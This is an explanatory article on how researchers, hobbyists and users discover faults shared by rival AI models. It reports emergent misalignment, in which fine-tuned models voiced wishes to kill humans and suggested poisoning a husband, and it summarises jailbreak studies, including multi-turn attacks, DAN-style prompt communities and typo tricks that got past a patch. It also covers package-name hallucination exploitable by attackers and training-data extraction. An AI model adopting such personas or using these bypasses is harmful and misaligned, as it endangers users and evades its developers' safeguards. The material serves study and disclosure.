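# Who discovers failures shared by rival AI models: researchers, hobbyists, bounty hunters and users

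## What a cross-model failure is and why routine testing misses it

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A handful of competing companies build the leading models, and each company tests a model before releasing it. Some faults still appear in models from several companies, and often someone outside those companies notices them.

A harmless example spread online in early 2026. It asks whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 or 100 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the question to Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, and all three recommended walking. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, ran a larger version for Opper, a company that sells access to many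 models through one service. On a single try, 42 of the 53 models chose walking, including eight of Anthropic's nine, 11 of OpenAI's 12 and every model from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek. Over ten repeats, only five models chose driving every time, and 33 never did. Some people also get the question wrong. Of 10,000 people given the same two options, 71.5% chose to drive.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) measured how strongly seven models leaned towards each answer across six phrasings. Six of them leaned towards walking every time, so an unlucky wording doesn't explain the result. Hiding or contradicting the distance moved all seven towards driving, so the stated distance seems to push models towards the wrong answer. The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, leaned towards driving on all six phrasings, yet in Wunderlich's test it chose driving in only one run out of ten. Whether a model shows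 the fault depends partly on how the tester asks, which is a reason to treat any count of affected models as approximate.

A *cross-model failure* is a fault that appears in models from several rival developers, with the same or a similar trigger. The vocabulary for the more serious cases comes from safety and security work. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common system for reporting AI problems, defines a *flaw* as conditions or behaviour that let a system violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw can exist without anyone having been harmed or having intended harm. The paper uses *incident* for cases where harm, loss or a violation has occurred. A *discovery channel* is a group outside the developer, with its own access and motives, through which failures come to light.

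### Why rivals fail alike

If models from different companies failed independently, they would share a fault only occasionally, by coincidence. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers from two public leaderboards. They took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option. They excluded the other questions because two good models agree mostly when both are right, which would make overall agreement misleading.

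If two models both get a four-option question wrong and choose at random among the three wrong answers, they will pick the same one a third of the time. On HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average pair picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions of up to ten options each, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% expected by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM matched more often than chance would predict.

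A shared developer raised the figure, but by only about two percentage points on HELM, where accuracy had a much larger effect. The paper's regression coefficients add up to roughly 74% for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. (On Hugging Face the two effects were closer in size.) So the strong models that compete for the same customers are also the most likely to share mistakes.

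The similarity between the models' errors is real, but its exact size is uncertain, and the 60% figure probably overstates it somewhat. Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and some answers marked wrong may be right. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) ran three models on 1,500 questions about images. On 134 of them, every usable answer was the same unofficial option, and the paper treats the official answers to these questions as needing a check. It also used a stricter baseline than random choice. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% when their answers were randomly matched across questions.

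Models from 2026 also share errors when judging which of two answers is better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors correlated at 0.42 between frontier models (the most capable ones) from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Gemini. Six frontier judges together provided about as much independent information as 1.88 judges with unrelated errors. Adding five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, raised that to 3.83. Switching to another leading provider added almost no independence, which fits the warning in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) that counting providers may overstate how diverse a set of models is.

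The causes of these shared failures are less certain than the failures themselves. One obvious possible cause is the training text, much of which developers take from the same public web. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to large shared collections, such as those derived from Common Crawl, an archive of scraped web pages. It also points to a common architecture and the common training goal of predicting the next word. In the car-wash case, the training text may explain the failure because people write a great deal about walking short distances but rarely mention that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

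After this first stage, called pretraining, developers tune a model on human judgments about which answers are better. If raters at different companies reward the same sort of helpfulness, the models may become more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests this and shared training text as possible explanations for its finding that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions. But these correlations overstate how similarly the models forecast, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Even two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors.

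*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) attributes the similarity between models to tuning. Fortier, Chen and West argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) that the similarity probably starts earlier. In their controlled experiments, the first stage of tuning could reveal and amplify convergence between outputs but could not introduce it, and prompting alone produced a similar narrowing in models without such tuning. They studied similarity of output rather than error, but if the result carries over to errors, changing the raters or the tuning data won't by itself remove a shared fault.

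Two further causes are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. Developers compare versions of their models on the same public benchmarks, so they improve the same skills and get no information about the rest. They also train on text written by other companies' models, sometimes deliberately and sometimes because the web now contains so much of it, and this could pass a fault from one company's models to another's. In one odd case, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from Writer, a smaller company, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

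### What routine testing consists of and what gets past it

*Routine testing* means the benchmarks, red-teaming and trials that a developer runs before releasing a model. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. In red-teaming, people try to make the system fail. A trial gives a nearly finished version to a limited group of users. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, complain that red-teaming in practice concentrates on individual models, neglects the products and settings around them, and happens mostly in English.

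Routine testing catches many failures, but a benchmark or red-team exercise starts from somebody's idea of what might go wrong. Staff at rival companies read the same papers and often run the same benchmarks, so they miss some of the same failures, for much the same reasons that their models share errors.

Routine testing can miss a failure because nobody has written a test for it. Probably nobody would have put a question about walking to the car wash into a benchmark before it became a joke online. After that, similar questions were easy to write. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 questions around similar hidden impossibilities and gave them to 12 models. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight of the 12 avoided it less than 30% of the time. The researchers had kept only questions that already made a strong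 model fail, so these figures show that the weakness persisted in models of mid-2026 but give little indication of how often a user would meet it.

Routine testing can also miss failures that are specific to certain countries. Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pluralis v0.1* that standard safety benchmarks cover dangers recognised worldwide, and that benchmark makers filter out questions on which regions disagree. For example, packing an e-cigarette for a trip is unremarkable in most countries but illegal in Singapore. Tests that leave Singapore out won't catch a chatbot that tells travellers they can take one there.

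**The test is shorter or simpler than real use.** Many safety benchmarks send one prompt and score one reply, whereas people hold conversations. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco study, Conley and Chang (2026) used both single prompts and longer conversations to try to make 15 models from five developers produce answers that a safe model should refuse. Cisco is a networking company that also sells security products for AI systems, so it has an interest in showing that models need protection. Conley and Chang sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also made a total of 6,986 attempts across the 15 models in longer conversations, where the attacker could adapt to each reply. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded for one model from each developer.

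| Model | Single prompt | Longer conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, non-reasoning (xAI) | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Grok and Nova 2 Lite looked equally weak in single-prompt tests, but in conversation Grok was the most vulnerable of all 15 models and Nova 2 Lite the least. All three Amazon models did better in conversation, so longer tests aren't always harder. But the other four developers each have at least one model with the same weakness in conversation, and single-prompt tests miss much of it.

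The success rates are less reliable than the gap between single prompts and conversations. Conley and Chang included many prompts already known to succeed often, and they tested the models at only one point in time, without the extra filters that a finished product may have. The single prompts and the conversations also seem to cover different requests, so the length of the exchange may not explain the whole gap.

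**A safety score can measure something other than safety.** Conley and Chang cite a meta-analysis by Ren and colleagues in which scores on many safety benchmarks rose and fell with a model's general ability, so a better score can simply mean a more capable model. Scores also depend on what the test counts as a success. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, avoided the trap in 27.1% of the trap questions of Wu and colleagues. In another 44.0%, it acknowledged the problem but went along with the impossible task anyway. It would score about 71% on a test that gave credit for mentioning the problem, but 27% on a test of the advice the user ends up with.

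Automatic grading makes shared faults even harder to catch. Testers often have one model grade another's answers, and Kim and colleagues found that the grader marks wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same answers itself.

### How long a fault stays open

Three intervals describe how fast a failure comes to light and goes away. The *discovery delay* runs from the release of the first affected model to the first known sighting of the failure. The *disclosure delay* runs from that sighting to public notice. The *repair delay* runs from the first report, to whichever company it goes, until a fix, and it has a separate value for each affected developer. An invented case shows how they fit together:

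- 1 March: company A releases a chatbot with a flaw. Company B's chatbot, released in April, has the same one.
- 30 May: a user notices it in both.
- 4 June: she reports it to A, and only to A.
- 24 June: A fixes it.
- 29 July: she publishes, and B hears of it for the first time.
- 12 September: B fixes it.

The discovery delay here is 90 days and the disclosure delay is 60 days. The repair delay is 20 days for A and 100 days for B, which did not know about the failure for the first 55 of those 100 days.

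Some of the disclosure delay may be deliberate. Under *coordinated disclosure*, a long-standing custom in software security, the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes only once the vendor has had time to fix the problem. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) takes this custom as its model for AI. It protects users when only one vendor is affected, but a cross-model failure affects several. Longpre and colleagues note that recipients of reports don't pass them on by default, so the finder has to contact each affected company herself. The user in the invented case waited until A had finished its fix before publishing her article, which left B's customers exposed for 45 days to anyone who had read it.

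Real cases seldom have such clear dates. In the car wash case, GPT-4o never chose driving in Wunderlich's ten runs. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Jo's paper is dated 25 February 2026. If the model already answered this way at launch, a very widely used chatbot had the fault for about 21 months before anyone wrote a paper about it, though somebody may well have seen it earlier without thinking it important.

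### Who finds them

Longpre and colleagues argue that outsiders are needed because developers can't identify every critical flaw in their systems, especially flaws that appear when people use them in settings nobody considered during development. Some of these outsiders are academic and non-profit researchers, who look systematically and publish what they find. Hobbyists gather in online communities to collect *jailbreaks*, inputs that make a model produce what its safety training or filters should block. Others work for money, through prize competitions or *bug bounties*, which are standing offers to pay for reports of flaws that fall within stated rules. Ordinary users mostly aren't looking for failures, but there are so many users that some run into failures too rare for any test to catch. Some failures also surface through people who never used the model, such as victims of its output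 and the courts that hear their cases.

Developers also find shared faults. *Pluralis* found recurring failures in leading models that the usual safety benchmarks don't cover. A Google DeepMind researcher co-led the work, and its co-authors include Microsoft and Amazon staff.

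## Academic and non-profit research

Researchers at universities and non-profits mostly access AI models as any customer does, paying to query the closed ones and downloading the open-weight ones. They are rewarded for publishing, so they need evidence that will persuade other researchers. They start from an odd result or a hypothesis and design a controlled test that compares two cases differing only in the suspected cause. They then repeat the test on models from several developers, and many notify the affected companies before publishing.

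### Emergent misalignment

Companies often *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on a small set of examples to suit it to a particular job. In February 2025, Jan Betley of the Berkeley non-profit Truthful AI and his colleagues reported that fine-tuning on one narrow task could make a model malicious on unrelated subjects. They called this *emergent misalignment*. It appears only after the further training, so a developer could test the released model thoroughly and still miss the problem.

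Betley described the discovery as an accident in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). His group was studying how well models can describe themselves. After the group fine-tuned models on risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of $100 over a certain $50, the models described themselves as risk-seeking, although the examples never used that word. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code that wasn't labeled as bad. When asked, the resulting model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment, meaning how well its goals fit human values, at 40.

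That low score made the researchers wonder whether the model really was misaligned. It refused to give them a napalm recipe, but then gave alarming answers to harmless questions. When asked for its wish, it wrote that it would like to kill humans who were dangerous to it, and it advised someone fed up with her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze.

The comparison models help narrow down the cause. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never answered like this. Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain it, because Betley and colleagues saw no misalignment in models fine-tuned on secure code, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. Betley's group also tested models fine-tuned to stop refusing dangerous requests, and these gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often. Emergent misalignment therefore differs from a jailbreak. *Activation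 Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that an affected model can still refuse a directly harmful request.

The study's best-known figure is that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. That figure comes from eight questions which, according to Schreiber and Goldstein, the researchers picked afterwards for "showcasing interesting behavior". On 48 questions the researchers fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is the better estimate of how widespread the behaviour was.

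Betley and colleagues then looked for the effect in other models. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed it less often than GPT-4o, and the smaller GPT-4o mini showed it only when they asked for answers in the form of code. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the team also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Researchers at Imperial College London produced the effect without code, by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Their models gave malicious answers 40% of the time. They found the effect in Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

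OpenAI replicated the finding within four months. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers to each. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the incorrect answers, but not the correct ones, made it broadly misaligned. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

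To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning, picked the 1,000 that looked most promising out of 2.1 million, and strengthened each one to see how the model behaved. One feature, which they labelled a "toxic persona", had an especially strong effect. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the feature directly.

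On this account, a model learns to imitate many sorts of character from its original training text, and fine-tuning on bad examples brings out a nasty one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this by identifying the persona in a model before any such fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which questions it will answer badly afterwards. If the persona does come from the original text, overlap in rival companies' training data would help explain why their models share the fault.

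Later replications have made the effect look less general. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models on secure and insecure code, then measured how much worse the insecure-code version of each model did at completing 240 unfinished sentences. One sentence was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. When trained on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, and when trained on insecure code, it wrote that the speaker would fetch a gun. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the 12 open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both training runs. Three more showed it in one run.

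Both consistent cases had over 200 billion parameters, and larger models were more susceptible overall. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship with size among eight open-weight models, but the ones it singles out have 31 billion parameters or fewer, so the two results may be compatible. The two newest models in that comparison, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, possibly because the fine-tuning method has less effect on its unusual architecture. All eight models also became less coherent after fine-tuning, and some of what looks like malice in such tests may be loss of ability.

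*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) goes further, suggesting that the effect partly reflects quirks of the datasets and test questions. Such quirks can't easily explain OpenAI's result, since the same model wrote the correct and incorrect answers to the same requests. But training conditions matter a great deal. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers made half of the training data ordinary chat, and five of their six models then showed almost no misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned, and that stopping at that point kept an average of 93% of what they would have learned. Insecure code also seems to be one of the weaker triggers, so the low count of two models in 12 may not hold for training on bad advice.

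A similar failure may occur even without fine-tuning. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) puts eight examples of bad financial or sports advice in the prompt and then asks about other subjects. It identifies Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 as susceptible, which extends the problem to closed models from two more developers.

### Invented software packages

Programmers build software partly from *packages*, ready-made pieces of code that they download by name from public registries. PyPI is the main registry for Python, and npm is the main one for JavaScript. A model that writes code sometimes generates instructions to install a package that doesn't exist.

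Lanyado, a security practitioner, was the first to draw wide attention to invented package names. On 6 June 2023, he warned in *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?* that attackers could exploit them. He had asked GPT-3.5 Turbo 457 programming questions, and almost 30% of them drew at least one invented package, as he later recalled in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. His follow-up in March 2024 covered more languages and models from several companies.

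Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) then measured the problem systematically in *We Have a Package for You!*. They gave 16 models two sets of tasks, one taken from popular questions on the programmers' site Stack Overflow and the other written by a language model from the descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples. The researchers identified the packages the code needed by reading the installation commands and by asking the model that wrote it, as a user might. They then checked every name against lists of real packages from January 2024.

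Of the 2.23 million packages the models named, 19.7% did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open-source ones, and the models invented 205,474 different names. For the models that Lanyado also tested, his rates were four to six times higher. The difference in units may explain part of the gap, because his first study counted a question as a failure even if, for example, only one of ten packages named in response did not exist.

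Anyone can publish a package under an unused name on PyPI or npm, which don't review first uploads. An attacker can therefore put malicious code under a name that a model has invented and wait for the model to recommend it to somebody else. Checking that the package exists won't protect that user, because the attacker has already registered it. The attack depends on the model repeating the name, so Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same false name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%.

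To test whether people would install such a package, Lanyado uploaded a harmless one under a name that models kept suggesting, a slightly wrong version of a real package's name. Willison's short note about the follow-up, *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, reports 30,000 downloads in three months. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a figure of more than 15,000 and adds that it isn't clear whether AI-written code caused them. The test shows that a wrong name can attract downloads, but not how many came from people following a chatbot's advice.

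All 16 models invented packages, but 81% of the false names each appeared in only one model's output. The study covers the leading companies only partially, because its three commercial models all came from OpenAI.

Churilov, an independent researcher, filled much of that gap in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026). He ran the same tasks on five newer models from four developers in April 2026 and rechecked the names against the live registries in November.

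| Model | Study | Invented share of packages named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI), best of 16 | Spracklen and colleagues | 3.59% |
| Three OpenAI models together | Spracklen and colleagues | 5.2% |
| 13 open-source models together | Spracklen and colleagues | 21.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | Churilov | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | Churilov | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Churilov | 4.77% |
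| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) | Churilov | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (OpenAI) | Churilov | 5.02% |

The comparison across years is approximate because Churilov took names from installation commands and import statements rather than asking the models for lists. Still, the best models seem to have improved little in two years, while DeepSeek's leading open-weight model has caught up with its closed rivals. Smaller models remain much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models averaged 24.7% for Python.

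All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names. These are under 5% of the 2,282 false names he found, but an attacker who registered one of them could reach customers of all four companies that make the models, if the registry allowed the name. Over half differ from a real package's name by one character. Churilov suggests that the models learned the same loose or informal names from the same public tutorials and posts, in which case one company can't fix the problem for the others.

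Exploitation looks rare so far. About six months after the tests, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, and at least one of those packages carried malware. Some of the others may belong to researchers or defenders who wanted to stop attackers from using the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

Spracklen and colleagues reported their results to OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, and all four said they would take them into account in future models. The 2026 rates suggest that at least OpenAI and DeepSeek have yet to eliminate the fault. A company might hesitate to use one remedy in the 2024 paper, further training on valid package names. It cut a DeepSeek model's rate from 16.14% to 2.66%, but also lowered its score on a standard coding test from 51.4% to 25.3%.

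### From discovery to publication

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) is one of the few papers that give the dates needed to calculate a disclosure delay. It describes a type of prompt that made ChatGPT abandon its usual style and reproduce passages from its training data, which can include private information. The researchers recovered more than ten thousand passages for about $200.

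The researchers discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August, and gave the company 90 days before publishing in November. The 90 days ended on 28 November. If they published that day, 140 days passed between discovery and publication, including the 50 before they told OpenAI.

The prompt worked on ChatGPT but on no other commercial model the researchers tried. The underlying weakness was common, though. Using simpler prompts, they extracted memorised text from all nine fully open models they tested, which came from three model families. They shared their findings with the developers of every model in the study, not only ChatGPT's developer, which had the most urgent problem.

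Formal publication can take much longer than 90 days. Spracklen and colleagues chose their models from a January 2024 leaderboard and released a preprint, a version made public before peer review, that June. The conference version appeared in 2025. Preprints keep most of this wait from delaying disclosure, but the models go out of date in the meantime. Schreiber and Goldstein replicated emergent misalignment in GPT-4o in May 2026 using a version from August 2024. A model can also change during an experiment. Churilov requested DeepSeek V3.2 under a general name, and some responses came back labelled as a V4 model.

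Private reports can also become public by accident. Churilov sent his list of shared names to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a security company, on 29 April 2026. The next day he mistakenly uploaded it to a public repository, and he didn't notice until 23 July. He later compared the exposed names with similar unpublished ones and found no sign that exposure had led to more registrations, although the groups were too small to reveal anything but a large increase. He also had trouble reporting the problem to npm, whose security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports.

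### Incentives and limits

Academic careers depend on publications and citations, and conferences and journals generally prefer new findings to confirmations of old ones. This encourages researchers to look for failures nobody has described and to lead with the most striking version, as with the 20% figure for emergent misalignment. Conference deadlines also limit how long they can keep checking.

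Checking whether a known fault persists in this year's models tends to earn less credit than finding something new. Emergent misalignment is a partial exception. It was so surprising that many groups followed it up, but most of them added a new trigger, explanation or remedy. Churilov paid for nearly all of his study himself, with some free credit from Google. He estimates that the queries would cost about $1,160, which is a small amount for a university department but a lot for someone with no funding and no job that rewards the result.

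Cost affects both whether researchers look for shared failures and what they find. Spracklen and colleagues say a lack of funds limited the number of commercial models they tested. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini on its lowest reasoning setting to save money. The model declined or failed to produce usable code for 31.5% of the tasks, so its invention rate covers only the remaining tasks.

Developers' terms of use may also prohibit some kinds of testing, and researchers who break them risk losing the accounts their work depends on. Some researchers therefore ask for safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. Academic ethics can rule out useful experiments too. Spracklen and colleagues decided against uploading harmless packages under invented names, partly because this would mislead people and might breach the registries' terms. Lanyado did upload one, so the evidence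 on downloads comes from a practitioner.

Outside researchers are most limited in finding causes, because they can't inspect a closed model's internals or see its training data. The persona explanation for GPT-4o came from OpenAI staff, who could examine the model's internal activity and train their tool on part of its original data. Schreiber and Goldstein could not save intermediate versions of GPT-4o during fine-tuning, so they had to rely on open-weight models to show when misalignment set in. Outside researchers can often establish causes in open-weight models, but for closed ones they need the developer's help or have to infer the cause from behaviour.

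Academic methods can produce a usable estimate of how common a fault is, which a screenshot can't. The estimate depends on what researchers count as an instance. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) separates packages that a model invents unprompted from those it invents because the user asked about something fictional. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* found that mistaking Python's built-in components for invented packages would raise the language's average rate from 24.7% to 32.3%. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a detector flagged 179 package names as inventions, but about half of them existed on PyPI, some as suspicious lookalikes. Churilov's corrections lowered his rates by about a fifth and cut his list of shared names from 127 to 104. Researchers have applied similar methods to sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user) and glitch tokens (fragments of text that make a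 model behave erratically).

Controls can also help explain a strange result. In early August 2023, while Nasr and colleagues were preparing their report to OpenAI, several other people independently found the same behaviour in ChatGPT. They saw it output unrelated text but didn't realise that the text came from its training data. Nasr and colleagues had also missed this at first. They confirmed the source by comparing the output with nine terabytes of text they had assembled from public collections.

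## Hobbyists and online jailbreak communities

Many of the people who try to make chatbots fail do it as a hobby. They type whatever they think might produce something strange into public chatbots and post a screenshot when it works. Other people copy the idea and change it. Most of this happens on X (formerly Twitter), Reddit and Discord, a chat service whose groups people join by invitation. Hobbyists mainly collect jailbreaks, but their experimenting has also turned up faults nobody was looking for.

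### Who they are and why they do it

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked chatbots. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers started with the most active people in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The group included professors, software engineers, an artist, a student and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Some tested AI systems for a living, but most attacked chatbots in their own time.

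Most of the interviewees jailbroke models for fun or out of curiosity. One described getting trapped for an hour or two by a question they hadn't meant to explore. Many were also worried about harm, and one wanted to show the public that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not have his company's models under control. Attention and the prospect of work were also motives. One interviewee's request for a rap song in the style of Chaucer reached 100,000 people, and another hoped to be hired to do this kind of work.

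None of the interviewees said they wanted to cause harm. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people are unlikely to admit to anything illegal, and they chose to study people who share their methods openly, so their findings don't cover anyone who looks for jailbreaks in order to use them.

An attack usually took between 15 minutes and an afternoon. The interviewees worked by trial and error, often starting from someone else's prompt, and one compared the exchange of ideas on Twitter to improvised comedy. Most kept no organised record of what they had tried, though many thought they should, so it is often unclear how many attempts it took to get the result shown in a screenshot. Their methods were useful to professionals too. One interviewee on a company's red team said the team had started with an academic framework, then gone back and done what Twitter users were doing.

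### A year of shared jailbreaks

One interviewee estimated that the active circle on Twitter had at most a dozen people. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, measured the much larger scene that developed over the following year. They collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, which came from 803 accounts.

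About 79% of those accounts shared a jailbreak only once, but 28 accounts kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The most prolific account posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

The researchers grouped the jailbreaks by similarity of wording and found 131 clusters, which they call "communities", although the members are prompts, not people. About 91% of the clusters contained fewer than nine prompts, and these involved two accounts and lasted 42 days on average. The 11 larger clusters averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people spread and rework the jailbreaks that work and drop the rest.

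To test how well the prompts worked, the researchers took five from each of the 11 large clusters and combined them with 390 questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's rules restricted. They put every question to six models five times and counted an attempt as successful only if the model answered the question. The table shows the results for questions about illegal activity.

| Model | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Most effective jailbreak |
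|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 5.3% | 51.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 1.3% | 54.4% | 100% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 12.7% | 49.3% | 85.3% |
| ChatGLM (Zhipu) | 11.3% | 46.8% | 96.7% |
| Vicuna (LMSYS, a research group) | 6.7% | 52.6% | 90.0% |
| Dolly (Databricks) | 77.3% | 77.2% | 89.3% |

The averages over all 13 subjects are less informative because the models often discussed some of them, such as legal advice and political lobbying, even without a jailbreak. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of all the questions without one.

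The prompts transferred well to other companies' models, although their writers had mostly targeted one company's. On FlowGPT, a website that asks users which model a prompt is for, about 93% of the jailbreaks were for ChatGPT's models. Hobbyists wrote the prompts, but measuring how far the weakness extended to other companies' models required researchers with a budget and a list of questions.

The study is less clear about how long jailbreaks keep working. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days, but a prompt can stay online after it stops working. Tests on three dated versions of GPT-3.5 provide better evidence. Prompts from the large clusters succeeded 68.5% of the time on the March 2023 version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. The earliest of these clusters dates from 8 January,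 so OpenAI seems to have taken between five and ten months to block most openly shared prompts.

That seems to conflict with the interviews, in which people reported that methods stopped working from one week to the next. The live chatbot may have changed more often than the dated versions. Inie and colleagues also found that specific techniques became outdated faster than the broader strategies behind them, such as role-play or a fictional setting.

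OpenAI's repair in November was narrow. The new version refused even to add one and one when the request included a known jailbreak prompt, so it was probably recognising the prompts themselves. Small changes to the wording got around the repair. Typing errors in 5% of the words raised the success rate of the most effective prompt from 47.7% to 77.8%.

### Glitch tokens

Some failures are unrelated to safety rules. In early 2023, two researchers found that OpenAI's models could not repeat certain strings of text, now called *glitch tokens*, and that some of these strings made the models evasive or abusive.

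A language model processes text as *tokens*, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. A separate program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and looks each one up in a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build this vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. They begin with single bytes, the small units in which computers store text. They then repeatedly find the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text and add the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token, until the vocabulary is full. Any string common enough in the sample gets its own token, even a username or a scrap of code.

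The model then learns from its training text how to use the tokens, but that text may be quite different from the tokenizer's sample. The model represents each token by a list of numbers, called an embedding, which training adjusts according to where the token appears. If a token never appears, its embedding stays near its starting values or shrinks towards zero, and acquires no meaning. When a user later types that string, the model has not learned how to handle it, and its output can be almost anything.

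Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* how they came across such tokens while working on something else. Although they were on a research training programme, SERI-MATS, they worked like hobbyists. They followed up an oddity, questioned a public chatbot about it and posted unfinished results on the forum LessWrong.

Two researchers had been sorting embeddings into clusters to see whether tokens with related meanings ended up together. To find out what each cluster was about, they looked up the token nearest its centre. The same few strange strings kept appearing, including SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan. A web search didn't explain them, so they asked ChatGPT. When they asked it to repeat SolidGoldMagikarp, it wrote "distribute".

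They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and it failed on a few thousand. They gave these to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which left 374 problem tokens, and judged about 133 of those "truly weird". When asked to repeat one of them, GPT-3 replied about half the time that the researchers were not a robot and about half the time that they were a banana, even though its settings should have produced the same answer every time.

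OpenAI had introduced this vocabulary with GPT-2 in 2019, about four years before the discovery. A partial repair came quickly. On 14 February 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins added a note that ChatGPT appeared to have been patched, but other OpenAI models still behaved strangely.

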